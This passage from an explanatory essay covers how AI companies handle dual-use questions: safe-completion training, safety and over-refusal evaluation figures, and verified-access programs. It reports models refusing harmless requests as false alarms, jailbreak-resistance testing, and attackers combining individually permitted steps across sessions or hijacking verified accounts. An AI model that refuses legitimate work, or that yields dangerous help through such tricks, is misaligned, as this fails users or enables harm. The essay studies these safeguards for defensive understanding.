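The best answer states that the hazard exists and explains how to manage it, but leaves out how to use it. A bare refusal is safe but earns little reward, so training pushes the model away from it. Adding a hint about how to use the hazard makes the answer slightly more helpful, but the loss in safety outweighs the gain. If the rule only separated acceptable requests from unacceptable ones, the model would have no reason to find the best answer.

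OpenAI ran controlled experiments comparing models given the new safe-completion training with models trained to refuse. It also compared two released products, GPT-5, which had the new training, and the older o3. The models with safe-completion training were safer on dual-use questions, and their remaining mistakes were less severe. They were also substantially more helpful, and both human and automated graders preferred their answers.

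The controlled experiments are better evidence than the comparison of GPT-5 with o3. Those two models differed in many ways besides their safety training, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from the new method. OpenAI also tested its own models under its own safety policy. A grader who disagreed with the company about which details are dangerous could score the same answers differently.

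### Later results

OpenAI has kept using the approach, and the Astra card gives more recent figures for biology. The scores run from 0 to 1. A higher score means safer answers in the first two rows and fewer unnecessary refusals in the last.

| Type of question | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Harmless | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

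Astra improved most on dangerous questions, but it was slightly more likely than Sol to refuse harmless ones. The figures don't isolate the effect of safe-completion training, because OpenAI changed other parts of Astra's safety training at the same time. For example, it trained the model to resist attempts to trick it. On a fixed set of such tricks for high-risk biology, Astra resisted 97.3% and Sol 5.8%. This gap overstates the difference in ordinary use, because the test consists of tricks that worked on older models.

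SecureBio, a non-profit organization that studies biological risks, ran its own test with OpenAI's safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. OpenAI's results changed in the same directions, but SecureBio found a larger drop in the share of harmless requests answered.

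OpenAI's and SecureBio's figures for dangerous requests measure different things and come from different questions, so OpenAI's scores of 0.97 or higher for Astra do not necessarily conflict with SecureBio's figure of about 83%. SecureBio counts an answer as a refusal if it blocks the request or gives nothing of substance, and it has noted that the other answers vary in risk. A response that explains a danger in general terms might therefore count as safe in OpenAI's test but as a failure to refuse in SecureBio's. As models give more partial answers, refusal counts will become less informative, and evaluators will need to grade what each answer contains.

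*ALTSTEER* (2026) uses a more cautious method to produce similar answers. It keeps the model's existing decision about what to refuse and changes only the form of the refusal, so that the user gets an explanation and a constructive alternative. This makes the model somewhat less helpful in ambiguous cases, but it avoids the risk that a model trained to say as much as it safely can will misjudge what is safe to say.

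That risk is greatest when a user asks many questions. Safe-completion training scores individual answers, but a series of safe answers can add up to a dangerous one, just as three harmless lines in the pump researcher's draft together identified the faulty check. OpenAI's account of Astra's cyber risks includes people who combine individually permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI therefore examines accounts as well as answers. If an account shows a worrying pattern, the company can switch the model to a stricter setting that refuses most dual-use cyber requests, or suspend the account.

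### Different answers for different people

A model usually can't verify who is asking, so a single boundary for everyone will be too strict for some users and too loose for others. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic moved its boundary in August, cutting blocked biology requests by about 85% because so many had been false alarms. The company still bars dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If the change removed only false alarms, most of the earlier blocks had stopped legitimate users, but the figure doesn't show whether any dangerous requests now get through.

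Anthropic is stricter about cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic passes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. Verified security professionals can apply for broader access, and a separate program serves biologists whose work the safeguards impede. Anthropic says it is temporarily keeping a wide safety margin on cybersecurity while it works to reduce false alarms.

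Verifying users can greatly change what a model will do for them. OpenAI reports that with ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that involved writing a small program to prove that a flaw is real. It completed 92% for users of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's program for vetted defenders. Astra still limits these users, who got full answers to only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

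This is another form of restricted access, in which a model answers approved users instead of a committee sending them files. It has an advantage over a paper's withheld appendix, because the company can watch how approved users behave and withdraw access later. But a thief who takes over a verified account gets the same answers as its owner, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

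The pump researcher could use such a program to check her attack on a borrowed pump. A nurse who asked the ordinary version of the model about the same pump should still learn that the flaw exists and that wireless updates need to be off. Refusing to discuss the flaw at all would withhold a warning that the manufacturer had already published.
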